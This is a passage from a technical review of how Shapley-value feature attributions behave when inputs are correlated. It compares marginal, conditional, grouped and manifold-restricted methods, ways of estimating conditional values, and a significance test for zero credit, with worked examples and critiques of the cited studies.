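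The training method affects how unequal the attributions are. Lasso may keep one input and drop the other. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, so an input chosen early leaves less for its near-copies to explain. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the favoured input and the others, where ρ is their correlation. This formula overstates the effect. At a correlation of 0.9 it gives 5.3, but they measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. A random forest trains its trees separately, so the imbalance should shrink as trees are added.

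Their main test used 30 medical measurements from each of 569 breast tumours as inputs. They trained 50 boosted-tree models with different random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training, and ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed order in only 2%, because one input was clearly more important. Some of the instability came from giving each model a different split of the data. With the split fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

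In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated income inputs and 25 retrained models, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which model the lender used. But Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in real data from LendingClub, because the correlated inputs differed enough in importance.

They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair was unstable, meaning that its order in three or more of the 20 models differed from the majority order. One unstable pair is enough to count a whole dataset, even if both inputs are near the bottom of the ranking, so this figure is easy to misread. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more, which have far more pairs.

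DASH, the proposed remedy, averages the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and reports inputs as tied when their averages are too close to separate. On the tumour data, averages over 25 models still reversed the most unstable pair 30% of the time. With 50 models the rate fell to zero, but only 50 were available, so every average may have used the same models. DASH also describes what a training procedure tends to produce, while an auditor may have to explain one deployed model. That model already has a fixed, reproducible ranking, and averaging in 24 models that the bank does not use could hide what it does.

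### Does the theorem apply to conditional values?

Caraker and colleagues extend the theorem to "conditional SHAP" for inputs with equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. They conclude that switching to conditional values does not remove the instability.

For exact copies it does, because their conditional values are equal in every model and there is no order to reverse. The paper's setting excludes this case by requiring correlations below 1. For near-copies the order can still change, but the difference at stake is small. In a linear model b1x1 + b2x2 whose inputs have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the gap between the two explained-variance credits is

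(b1² − b2²)(1 − ρ²)

Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.98 and retraining replaces the model f(x) = x1 with f(x) = x2. The conditional shares of x1 and x2 change from 52% and 48% to 48% and 52%, while the marginal shares change from 100% and 0% to 0% and 100%. A flip rate counts each change as one reversal, although a reader would hardly notice the change in the conditional shares. The theorem therefore still applies to conditional values, but they avoid most of the practical harm.

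The paper's experiments cannot settle the matter because they do not compute conditional values. They compare what the paper calls "marginal" and "interventional" TreeSHAP, but the SHAP package's interventional mode computes marginal values. The sample code behind the other results supplies no background data, so the package uses the path-dependent method. Caraker and colleagues warn that the interventional mode does not exactly implement "causal/conditional SHAP" in Janzing and colleagues' sense, but this adds to the confusion because Janzing and colleagues argued for the marginal rule and against the conditional one.

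The paper's simulation results are also inconsistent. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the inputs' true effects, one set gives a flip rate of 48% and a finer set gives 0%. The paper's estimates of how different two inputs must be for a stable ranking are therefore unreliable, even for the methods it tested.

### Grouping correlated inputs

The simplest remedy for duplicates is to treat them as one player that joins a coalition as a unit. In the example with three copies of X1, the group gets 1 and Z gets 0.36, which restores the original ranking. In the loan example, income goes back to −9 and the two debt columns together get −15. Adding the debt columns' separate values instead gives only −14.

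Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if groups of inputs are independent of one another, their marginal and conditional values are the same. This extends the earlier result for independent inputs, because the inputs in a group join or stay out of a coalition together. Grouping also reduces the computation, for example from more than a billion coalitions for thirty inputs to 64 for six groups.

When inputs are valued as a group, the analyst learns nothing about the individual members. If a sensitive attribute and a harmless column are in the same group, the group's value does not show which of them the program reads. A two-step method such as the Owen value can divide each group's credit among its members. It protects the other groups from the effects of duplication, but under the conditional rule the copies still get equal shares, and the analyst must still choose between marginal and conditional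 values within each group.

The analyst also has to form the groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster the inputs with the maximal information coefficient, a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships. In real data, dependence usually weakens gradually from one input to the next, so the result depends on where the analyst separates one group from another.

Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, forms the groups automatically. Let v(S) be the change from the average prediction when the inputs in S are known. The method puts two sets S and T in the same group if v(S ∪ T) differs from v(S) + v(T) by more than a threshold. It then gives each group its joint value. This test detects interactions in the model under the marginal rule, and also detects correlations under the conditional rule. The number of tests grows only in proportion to n log n for n inputs.

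In Sivill and Flach's example, f(x) = x1 + x3 and x2 is a copy of x3. Shapley Sets groups x2 with x3 and gives x1 the same credit whether or not x2 is included. Sivill and Flach say that ordinary conditional values would rank both copies above x1. But if x1 and x3 are independent fair coin flips, x1 ranks above both copies at (1, 1, 1), with 0.5 against 0.25 for each copy. Their experiment supports the method better than this example does, since adding a copied column raised the average error of Shapley Sets only from 0.071 to 0.074.

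Under the conditional rule, almost any correlation between inputs counts as an interaction. Let f(x) = x1 + x2, with standard Gaussian inputs and a correlation of 0.5. At (1, 1), each input alone raises the expected output by 1.5, but together they raise it by 2 instead of 3, so they are grouped together unless the interaction threshold is high. Sivill and Flach found that the conditional groupings varied widely with the threshold. At worst, all inputs end up in one group, whose value is the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

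### Giving causes priority

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss as another response to redundancy, keep the inputs separate but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes its copy C, then C always comes after B, so it adds nothing and gets zero.

Kumar and colleagues write that C then leaves the values of the other inputs unchanged, but this depends on which orders are allowed. Suppose the second debt column in the loan example is a later copy of the first, and the analyst gives equal weight to all orders in which the original comes before the copy. Income comes first in one of these three orders, so its value is still −10. It returns to −9 only if the copy must also come after income.

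The method needs at least some causal knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues regard its sensitivity to how much the analyst knows as a serious limitation. It also favours early causes over the inputs that the model uses. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, for example, the two redundant inputs would get two thirds of the credit instead of 39%. This makes the values less useful for finding out which columns a program uses, though it may suit someone tracing where a prediction originates.

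### Scoring only what is unique

Two further methods measure what an input adds beyond the others, without dividing the total among the inputs. One of them, MinShap, uses an input's smallest contribution to any coalition. It relies on "null monotonicity", the assumption that an input that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing that coalition. Under this assumption, the smallest contribution is zero exactly when the input adds nothing to the set of all other inputs.

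The exclusive-or violates null monotonicity. Each coin contributes nothing on its own, so its smallest contribution is zero and MinShap would discard both. Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from two conditions on the causal graph. The first rules out independences that arise from exact cancellation, as in the exclusive-or. The second requires that the outcome does not influence any input, which is often untrue in medicine. In the breakfast example, diabetes raises the glucose reading, so carbohydrate intake gets a score of zero even though a good model needs it.

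Exact copies all get a score of zero, as they do under the minimal axiom. Suppose there are three copies of X1 in f(x) = x1 + 0.6z. An analyst who keeps only the inputs with positive scores will keep Z and discard 74% of the explained variance.

In simulations with 20 inputs and 3,000 cases, MinShap selected much the same inputs in each run. For a linear model with some interactions, the average overlap between runs was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for the common method of dropping one input and retraining. With smaller samples, MinShap missed more of the inputs that mattered, because a single low estimate among many is enough to rule an input out.

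*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compares each input only with its neighbours, a small set of inputs that depend strongly on it. The score divides the information that the input adds about the model's output, once its neighbours are known, by the information that the input and its neighbours carry together. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 if the input is redundant given its neighbours. Small neighbourhoods avoid the need to estimate information conditional on dozens of inputs at once, which is unreliable with limited data.

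Whether an input scores zero therefore depends on which neighbours the method selects. In the earlier example, f(x) = x1 and X1 is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, X2 and X3. The score of x3 is zero if its neighbourhood contains x1, but positive if it contains only x2. Screening the inputs in pairs cannot determine which neighbours to select, because it misses dependence that involves all three inputs together. If each exact copy of an input has another copy in its neighbourhood, all the copies score zero, including the one the program reads.

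Sengupta and colleagues compared MCIR with several methods, including marginal and conditional SHAP. MCIR had its clearest advantage when they added near-duplicates to the data. On real datasets, the best method depended on the criterion.

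## How marginal Shapley values mislead when inputs are correlated

Marginal values depend on the program's formula, so they can distinguish programs that conditional values cannot. But calculating them requires running the model on altered cases, and when inputs are correlated, many of these cases could never occur. Training does not ensure that the model's outputs for impossible cases are sensible, yet those outputs affect how much credit each input gets.

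Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset with two independent Gaussian inputs and a third column, X3 = X1X2, that an engineer has added. Suppose the case to explain is (2, 3, 6) and only x1 is known. The marginal rule takes the other two values from another case, such as (1, −1, −1), and runs the model on (2, −1, −1), even though 2 × −1 is −2. For six of the eight coalitions, almost every altered row violates X3 = X1X2. The empty and full coalitions leave rows intact.

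Frye and colleagues show the same problem with images of handwritten digits, where the marginal rule replaces some pixels of one digit with pixels from another. They found that most of the marginal credit came from very large coalitions, in which few pixels are replaced. When more pixels were replaced, the network could no longer make sensible predictions.

### A spline with two impossible regions

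Rozenfeld, who rejects conditional values, examines this weakness of marginal values in a later paper. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, uses a linear spline, which is a line with a bend in it:

f(x) = β0 + β1x1 + β12x1x2

X1 is a standard Gaussian variable, and X2 is 1 if X1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope is therefore β1 to the left of zero and β1 + β12 to the right. Two of the four combinations are impossible: a negative x1 with x2 = 1, and a positive x1 with x2 = 0.

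Let β0 and β1 be 0 and β12 be 1. The output is then 0 for every real case with a negative x1, and x1 for every other real case, with an average of 0.40. For the case (−2, 0), where the output is 0, the marginal value function is:

| Known inputs | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| x1 only | −1 |
| x2 only | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

The −1 comes from an impossible region. When only x1 = −2 is known, half of the altered rows have x2 = 1, and the formula gives −2 for these, although no real case has a negative output. The Shapley values are

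φ_1 = ½(−1 − 0.40) + ½(0 − 0) = −0.70

φ_2 = ½(0 − 0.40) + ½(0 − (−1)) = 0.30

At (−4, 0) the output is still 0, but the Shapley values become −1.20 and 0.80. The credit keeps growing as x1 falls, even though the real outputs are flat there.

The result also depends on the type of model. A decision tree continues horizontally where it has no data, instead of along a sloping line. The table compares the formula with two trees that have enough splits to match it on all real cases:

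| Program | Output at the impossible point (−2, 1) | Marginal value of x1 at (−2, 0) | Marginal value of x2 at (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula x1x2 | −2 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| Tree that splits on x2 first | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Tree that never splits on x2 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |

The two trees differ only in the other impossible region, where x1 is positive and x2 is 0. All three programs give the same outputs on real data, but the marginal Shapley value of x2 is positive, negative or zero depending on which program the analyst has. The conditional Shapley values are −0.20 for each input in all three programs, including the tree that never uses x2.

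### Outliers that the calculation creates

Frye and colleagues tested how often marginal values give the wrong explanation on data where the right explanation is known. They generated datasets of 10,000 cases, each with 20 inputs. In 99% of cases, all 20 inputs are noisy readings of the same hidden value, which is either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five inputs are readings of the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting outliers, and it classified every case correctly.

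A case is an outlier here because its first five inputs disagree with the rest, so a correct explanation should give those five the largest values. Marginal explanations failed to do this for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and about two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

Marginal Shapley values can mislead even when the model behaves sensibly on unrealistic inputs, as the forest did here. Suppose some of the last 15 inputs are known and close to 1. In about half of the altered rows, the other inputs come from a case whose readings are close to 0. These mixed rows are outliers by any reasonable standard, and the forest correctly flags them. The marginal calculation therefore compares the real outlier with artificial ones and gives credit to inputs that are not unusual.

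The test is strict, since one ordinary input among the top five counts as an error. It also favours conditional values because Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact conditional distributions, which analysts rarely know. But someone investigating a suspicious transaction would want to know which entries break the usual pattern, and the largest marginal values often belonged to the wrong ones.

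### Negative shares of a model's accuracy

Marginal values can also mislead an analyst who averages them across a dataset and reads each input's average as its share of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues compute the Shapley values of the probability that the model gives to each case's true class, then average them over all cases. These averages add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline, if the model makes predictions at random according to its own probabilities, so they can look like shares of the accuracy.

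In a synthetic dataset, one of two correlated inputs had a negative marginal total although it helped to predict the outcome. The inputs could represent the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, with death as the outcome. Severe cases usually get intensive treatment, so intensively treated patients die more often, but at any given severity more intensive treatment slightly reduces the risk.

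Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, 90% of them get intensive treatment, and 10% of the mildly ill do. The model gives the true probabilities of death:

| | Standard treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 20% | 10% |
| Severe illness | 80% | 70% |

The shares of accuracy are then:

| Input | Marginal | Conditional |
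|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.156 | 0.100 |
| Treatment | −0.019 | 0.037 |
| Total | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The marginal values correctly show that the model lowers its risk estimate for patients who get intensive treatment. But most of these patients are severely ill and many die, so the reduction counts against the model's accuracy. A reader could conclude that the model would do better without the treatment column, but it would do slightly worse. The conditional share cannot be negative here. When a model gives the true probabilities of a yes/no outcome, that share is twice the explained-variance credit.

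The same thing happened with real data on abalone, a kind of shellfish. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone was older than the median age from eight measurements, including four weights and three lengths. The weights and lengths are tightly correlated. One input had a large negative marginal total, while the conditional totals were all positive.

### Models that agree on every real case

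The spline example showed that programs with the same outputs on real cases can have different marginal values. Frye and colleagues explain how general this is. If 20 inputs all derive from three underlying quantities, then 17 independent equations hold among the inputs in every real case. For example, if a file has both monthly and annual income, annual income minus 12 times monthly income is always zero. A developer can add such an expression to any of the model's inputs without changing its predictions for real cases, but the marginal values will usually change.

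A program can therefore hide its dependence on a sensitive attribute by recalculating that attribute from proxies. In the census experiment described earlier, the marginal value for sex fell to zero even though hardly any predictions changed.

### When unusual inputs matter

Defenders of marginal values can reply that a model's behaviour on unusual inputs is a real property of the model. The causal case for marginal values treats the program as accepting any input, and deployed programs do receive strange ones. Suppose x2 in the spline comes from a separate sensor, which fails and reports 1 when x1 is −2. The formula would return −2, while the trees would return 0. An engineer would want to know about this difference before installing either program, and could not learn of it from conditional values. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend marginal values for debugging and for finding out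 how a model works.

The reply is strongest for combinations that are rare in the training data but possible. A lender that expands into a new country may get many applicants with high incomes and no credit history, even if it has hardly any today. The reply is much weaker for combinations that are mathematically impossible. If the bank's software always calculates X3 as X1X2, no change in the population will produce an applicant for whom the two differ.

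Marginal averaging is a crude test even for rare combinations. It mixes values as if the known inputs were independent of the missing ones, and people seldom expect inputs to change in that way. An auditor worried about a particular shift can learn more by running the model on cases that represent it. And if the question is which inputs carry information about the prediction, the unrealistic rows are a drawback, as Gnasso argues.

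### ManifoldShap and other restricted averages

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. Blöbaum and Minorics had also worked with Janzing on the causal case for marginal values. ManifoldShap takes the missing values from the whole population, as the marginal rule does, but discards any altered row outside a region Z of realistic cases:

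v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) ∈ Z]

Here X_rest follows its population distribution before discarding, whatever x_S is. The analyst either chooses Z, for example as the smallest region containing 99% of the data, or trains a classifier to separate real rows from altered ones.

For an applicant who earns $200,000, ManifoldShap averages over everyone's debts except those that would be unrealistic at that income. A larger Z brings the values closer to marginal ones but gives less protection against odd behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

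Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused input gets a value of zero if Z consists of a separate range for each input and the unused input always lies within its own range. The proof uses only the fact that changing the unused input then never moves a row into or out of Z, so Z can restrict the other inputs to a region of any shape.

But when an unused input is correlated with a used one, whether a row is realistic usually depends on both. If Z consists of the two possible regions in the spline example, ManifoldShap gives each input −0.20 for all three programs, as the conditional rule does, so x2 gets credit even in the tree that never splits on it. The guarantee therefore tends to fail for the same unused inputs that conditional values credit.

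Taufiq and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a second program could return f inside Z and 0 outside it. The two programs agree on all realistic cases, but the second depends on the supposedly unused input. This is a fair argument for someone who cares only about realistic behaviour, but it does not help an auditor who wants to know which columns the first program uses.

In experiments, ManifoldShap often did better than either standard rule. One experiment used the model f(x) = x1 and two Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.85. ManifoldShap ranked the unused x2 above x1 in 4% of 500 cases, compared with more than 30% for conditional values and none for marginal ones. The researchers then changed the model to add 5x2 to its output, but only outside a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data. Marginal values now ranked x2 first in more than half of the cases, while ManifoldShap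 did so in about 10%.

A second experiment tested a deceptive model on COMPAS, a dataset about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. For realistic rows, the model used only race. For all other rows, it used only two artificial columns correlated with race. Both marginal and conditional Shapley values ranked an artificial column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an artificial column first. However, the deceptive model and ManifoldShap appear to use the same estimated region Z of realistic rows, and a real auditor would not know where a deceptive developer had drawn that boundary.

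The compromise fails when correlations are very strong. At a correlation of 0.99, realistic cases lie in a narrow band, so knowing x2 restricts x1 to a small range. ManifoldShap then behaves much like the conditional rule and gives credit to the input the model doesn't use.

Rozenfeld suggests another way to avoid unrealistic rows, which is to calculate marginal values separately within groups of similar cases. Rozenfeld tested this on about 680,000 French motor insurance policies, comparing each driver only with drivers of the same age. Drivers start with a risk score of 100, which can fall to 50 with safe driving, so 18-year-olds hardly ever have a score of 50. For a few very young drivers with a score of 50, the risk score had a very low marginal value within their age group, but its ordinary marginal value was not unusual. The low values could mean that these drivers were exceptionally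 safe or that their records were wrong.

Comparing people of the same age removes any credit for age. Rozenfeld restores that credit by giving age the difference between each age group's average prediction and the overall average, reasoning that age influences the score and not the reverse. The method therefore requires some causal knowledge, unlike the ordinary marginal calculation.

### How far the values can move

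Miroshnikov and colleagues make the contrast between the two rules precise by asking how much an explanation can change when the model changes slightly. Conditional values stay similar when predictions on real cases stay similar. The mean squares of all the inputs' conditional values also add up to no more than the variance of the output.

Two models have similar marginal Shapley values if their predictions are similar on the altered rows as well as the real ones. Suppose there are two inputs, and half the rows in a sample are real while the other half combine values drawn independently from the two columns. If the models differ by ε in root mean square on this sample, each marginal value differs by at most 2ε.

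If the models are known to be similar only on real cases, the result depends on how unrealistic the altered rows are:

- When altered rows can fall where no real case does, real behaviour does not generally determine the marginal values. In the spline's population, a model that returns 1 if x1 is negative and x2 = 1, and 0 otherwise, returns 0 for every real case. Yet at (−2, 0) its marginal values are 0.25 and −0.25.
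- When no combination is more than M times as common among altered rows as among real ones, there is a limit on how much the values can differ. The limit becomes looser as M grows.
- When there is no such M, the values can differ without limit even if every altered row is possible. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove this under an additional condition on how extreme the mismatch is.

Marginal values can be very large even if the inputs are not exact copies. Suppose two inputs share a component with a standard deviation of 1, each has its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model is f(x) = 10(x1 − x2). The output has a standard deviation of only 0.14, but when both inputs are close to 1, their marginal values are about 10 and −10. Each input's conditional values have a root mean square of at most 0.14.

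Retraining can expose the instability that correlated inputs cause. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) found that explaining a single ensemble did not resolve this instability, and that a very large single model made it worse.

Conditional values are unstable in a different way, because they can change when the population does. Taufiq and colleagues criticise them for this. In the earlier example with f(x) = x1, if the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.2 the following year, the conditional credit for x2 at (1, 1) falls from 0.3 to 0.1, even though the program is the same. The marginal values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 in both years.

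## Estimating conditional values from data

In most of the examples so far, the distribution of the inputs was known, so the conditional values could be computed exactly. An analyst with real data has to estimate the average output for every coalition. Errors in these estimates can give credit to an input whose true value is zero, or give zero to an input that should get credit.

Each coalition needs its own conditional distribution, and fourteen inputs have 16,382 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. Frye and colleagues could look up matching cases in their drug-use data because it has only ten yes/no inputs, but exact matches are rare for inputs such as income.

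### When nobody else matches

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that exact matching gives all inputs equal credit when each of the applicant's values is unique in the data. The estimate of v(S) is then her own score for every coalition except the empty one, so the first input in each ordering gets the whole difference from the average. In the loan example, income, debt and years at the address would get −8 each, instead of −9, −15 and 0.

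Even a tiny amount of random noise makes every value unique. When Sundararajan and Najmi added such noise to their diabetes data, all the inputs got identical credit, including those the model did not use. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the analyst must then decide how close two values must be to count as a match.

### Modelling the missing inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland developed a method that weights cases by similarity instead of requiring a match. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, describe its steps for a single coalition:

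1. Measure how far each training case is from the applicant on the known inputs, allowing for their scales and correlations.
2. Turn each distance into a weight that falls along a bell curve as the distance grows.
3. Keep the cases with the largest weights until they account for, say, 95% of the total weight.
4. Take the missing inputs from each of these cases, run the model, and compute the weighted average of the outputs.

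The estimate depends heavily on the width of the bell curve. A very wide curve weights all cases almost equally, which gives the marginal rule, while a very narrow one brings back the reliance on exact matches. Large coalitions are the hardest to estimate because few cases are close to the applicant on many inputs at once.

Aas, Jullum and Løland also proposed assuming a particular shape for the data. If the inputs are jointly Gaussian, the analyst only has to estimate their means μ and covariances Σ, and a standard formula then gives the distribution of the missing inputs for every coalition. Their expected values are

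μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

With one known and one missing input, each with mean 0 and variance 1, this is the correlation times the known value, as in the earlier examples. The analyst draws random values for the missing inputs from the distribution, runs the model on each draw and averages the outputs.

Incomes and debts are usually too skewed to be Gaussian. A Gaussian copula keeps each input's distribution and assumes only that the dependence between inputs is Gaussian. Suppose an applicant's income is at the 90th percentile, which corresponds to 1.28 on a standard Gaussian scale. If income and debt have a correlation of 0.6 on that scale, her debt is centred on 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.77 on the same scale, or the 78th percentile. The method draws values around 0.77 and converts each back into dollars using the percentiles of the actual debts.

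Generative models learn the distribution without assuming its shape, and can handle categories as well as numbers. One type fits a decision tree for each coalition. The tree sorts the training cases by their known inputs, and the fillers come from the cases in the same leaf as the applicant. Another type trains a single neural model for all coalitions. Frye and colleagues' version compresses each case into a few hidden variables and learns to reconstruct the case from them. An additional network learns to estimate the hidden variables from the known inputs alone, and reconstructing the case from these estimates supplies the missing inputs.

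### Learning the averages directly

An analyst can also estimate v(S) without fillers by training a regression model to predict the original model's output, f(X), from the inputs in S alone. The regression model's prediction can be used as v(S) because the conditional average has the smallest mean squared error of all predictions of f(X) from those inputs. The result still explains the original model because the regression model is trained to predict that model's output rather than the outcome.

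This method runs the original model only on real cases, so an auditor with a log of past applications and scores could use it without access to the program. The auditor can fit a separate regression for each coalition, or one for all coalitions that also receives a list of which inputs are missing. Training the single regression on every coalition for every case would turn 1,000 cases into 254,000 rows with eight inputs, and more than 65 million with sixteen. Frye and colleagues avoided this by picking coalitions at random during training.

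Regression was more accurate than the generative model on all four datasets tested, and it needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model. But the regression must be retrained for each model being explained, while a single generative model can help explain any number of models that use the same data.

### Which estimators work best

The true conditional averages are unknown for real data, so Frye and colleagues measure the squared difference between an estimate of v(S) and the model's full output, averaged over cases and coalitions. The correct averages give the lowest possible error, but that minimum is above zero because some inputs are missing. On the drug data, where exact matching was possible, the minimum was 0.0436. The error was 0.0441 for regression, 0.0536 for the generative model, and 0.0634 for marginal fillers.

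Olsen and colleagues compared many more estimators, using simulated data with eight Gaussian inputs so they could calculate the true Shapley values. They trained on 1,000 cases and explained 250 others. When the inputs were correlated, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected, because the data fit their assumptions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* repeated one of these experiments with data from a different distribution, and the methods that assume a particular shape for the distribution did notably worse.

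Regression works best when it has a similar form to the model being explained. Linear regression was the most accurate method for a linear model with correlated inputs, but did badly once the model included interactions. Olsen and colleagues recommend assuming a distribution only if it is nearly right, and otherwise using a generative model or a regression that resembles the model being explained. With only 100 training cases, ignoring the correlations became relatively more accurate, since there was too little data to learn them well.

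Speed also varies widely. In one of the simulations, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions because it ran the model almost 16 million times. A flexible regression took about 100 seconds to train and then half a second to explain all 250 predictions, but a neural network like Frye and colleagues' took almost 14 hours to train.

The tabular foundation model in the more recent comparison is TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It makes predictions from a table of examples without further training, so an analyst can use it for each coalition in turn. TabPFN had the lowest error on three of five real datasets. On one of these, the abalone data, the inputs had an average correlation of 0.89, and the error was 1.1 with TabPFN and 8.7 with marginal fillers. But on the wine data, where the model being explained was a random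 forest, TabPFN's error was between 0.129 and 0.145, hardly better than the 0.145 for marginal fillers. Regression with random forests had an error of 0.071.

### The path-dependent method for trees

The SHAP package's path-dependent method needs no extra model of the data, because it uses the shares of training cases in each tree's branches. The two equivalent trees in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* show why the result is neither the marginal nor the conditional value. Two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the model's output depends only on their signs:

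| | x1 negative | x1 positive |
|---|---|---|
| x2 positive | Output 1 (27% of cases) | Output 2 (39%) |
| x2 negative | Output 2.03 (33%) | Output 2.03 (1%) |

Tree A splits on x2 first and tree B splits on x1 first. For a case with a negative x1 and a positive x2, the output is 1 and the average is 1.74. If the sign of each input is all that matters for predicting the other, the calculations give:

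| Rule | v(x1 only) | v(x2 only) | Value of x1 | Value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.382 | −0.358 |
| Path-dependent, tree A | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |

The method mixes the two rules within each tree. If x2 is missing in tree A, the method averages over the first split using the shares for the whole population, which gives the marginal average. If x1 is missing, the method has already followed x2 into one branch and uses only the shares within that branch, which gives the conditional average. In tree B, the roles of x1 and x2 are reversed. For 27% of the population, x1 therefore has the larger effect in tree A and x2 has the larger effect in tree B. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two first splits score almost equally on standard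 training criteria, so training could plausibly produce either tree.

On the drug data, Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent values roughly followed the marginal ones but were larger for the most predictive input and somewhat smaller for the others. They attribute this to trees' tendency to split on the most predictive inputs first. Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that the path-dependent method assumes the inputs follow "the distribution generated by the tree", which may differ from the population's.

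A non-zero path-dependent value proves that some tree splits on the input, but not that the output depends on it. Suppose a tree splits on x2 and then makes the same split on x1 in both branches, with the same outputs. The output depends only on x1, but x2 gets credit if the share of cases with a high x1 differs between the branches.

### Testing whether the credit is zero

Even a good estimator will rarely return exactly zero, so an analyst needs to know whether a small estimate could be due to chance. Gnasso proposed a test for this in September 2026. It estimates an input's explained-variance credit and a 95% confidence interval, and rejects a credit of zero if the interval excludes it. The procedure has four steps:

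1. Divide the data into three parts. For each part, fit a Gaussian copula to the other two, so that no case helps to fit the copula used to evaluate it. This is called cross-fitting.
2. Draw 30 random orders of the inputs. For each case and order, use the copula to draw 20 sets of fillers before the input joins and 20 after.
3. Use the fillers to estimate the squared difference between the model's output and v(S), before and after the input joins. The drop in this squared difference, averaged over the orders, is the input's credit for that case.
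4. Average the credits over all cases, and calculate the interval from their spread.

Squaring creates a bias in the third step. An average of 20 outputs contains random error, and the square of an error is never negative, so errors inflate the squared difference. With B fillers, every credit is inflated by a factor of 1 + 1/B, which makes it 5% too large for 20 fillers. A credit whose true value is zero still averages zero, but as more data narrowed the intervals for the other inputs, those intervals would miss the true values more often. Gnasso therefore splits the fillers into two batches of ten, calculates the difference from the model's output separately for each, and multiplies the two differences. The two batches' errors are independent, so their product averages zero.

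Gnasso tested the intervals on f(x) = 2x1 + x2 + x3 with 500 cases and five independent Gaussian inputs, two of them unused. Over 100 repetitions, the intervals contained the true credit in 91% to 96% of them, depending on the input. In a similar simulation, the test rejected a true zero in 5% of 80 runs. When the input's coefficient was 0.25, compared with 1 for the other two inputs in use, the test detected it in 99% of runs.

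The test can reject zero credit for an input that the program does not use. With f(x) = 2x1 + x3 and a correlation of 0.8 between x1 and x2, the test rejected zero for the unused x2 in all 60 runs. These rejections are correct, because the true conditional credit of x2 is 1.28 out of 5. A version of the test for marginal credit rejected zero in only 5% of runs. On real data about concrete and California house prices, the conditional test found non-zero credit for all eight inputs in each dataset.

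### Correlated inputs and too few orders

The coverage of 91% to 96% was measured on independent inputs, for which conditional and marginal values are the same. When Gnasso gave x1 and x2 a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for x1 and 68% for x2. Coverage fell further with more data, because the intervals narrowed while the estimates varied almost as much as before. Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when inputs are nearly collinear.

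A simpler explanation fits the numbers. At this correlation, x1 contributes 8.41 if it comes before x2 and 0.76 if it comes after, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of the random orders put x1 first. If all the cases in one part of the data share the same 30 orders, there are only 90 orders in total, however many cases there are. The choice of orders alone then gives the estimate a standard deviation of 3.83/√90 = 0.40, which the reported standard error leaves out. Adding it gives almost exactly the spread that Gnasso observed:

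| Cases | Reported standard error | Spread expected with 90 orders | Observed spread | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 46% |

When inputs are independent and the model is linear, an input contributes the same amount in every order, so the main simulation could not reveal this problem. Gnasso notes that there should be at least about as many orders as cases to make this error negligible, but the experiments use 30 orders. With five inputs, an analyst could instead calculate all 32 coalitions. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso advises reporting one credit for the correlated group or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

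### Zero is at the edge

The true credit cannot be negative. If an input's credit is exactly zero, adding it never changes v(S), so its true credit is zero in every case and has no spread. Gnasso's proof that the estimates follow a bell curve assumes some spread, so it does not cover zero, the value being tested. The evidence that the test works there comes from simulation. A rejection rate of 5% in 80 runs means four rejections, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

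The credit may still be nonzero when a test fails to reject zero, so the upper end of the interval is more informative than the test result. In the main simulation, the intervals for the two unused inputs extended about 0.04 above the estimate, less than 1% of the output's variance.

### The wrong dependence model

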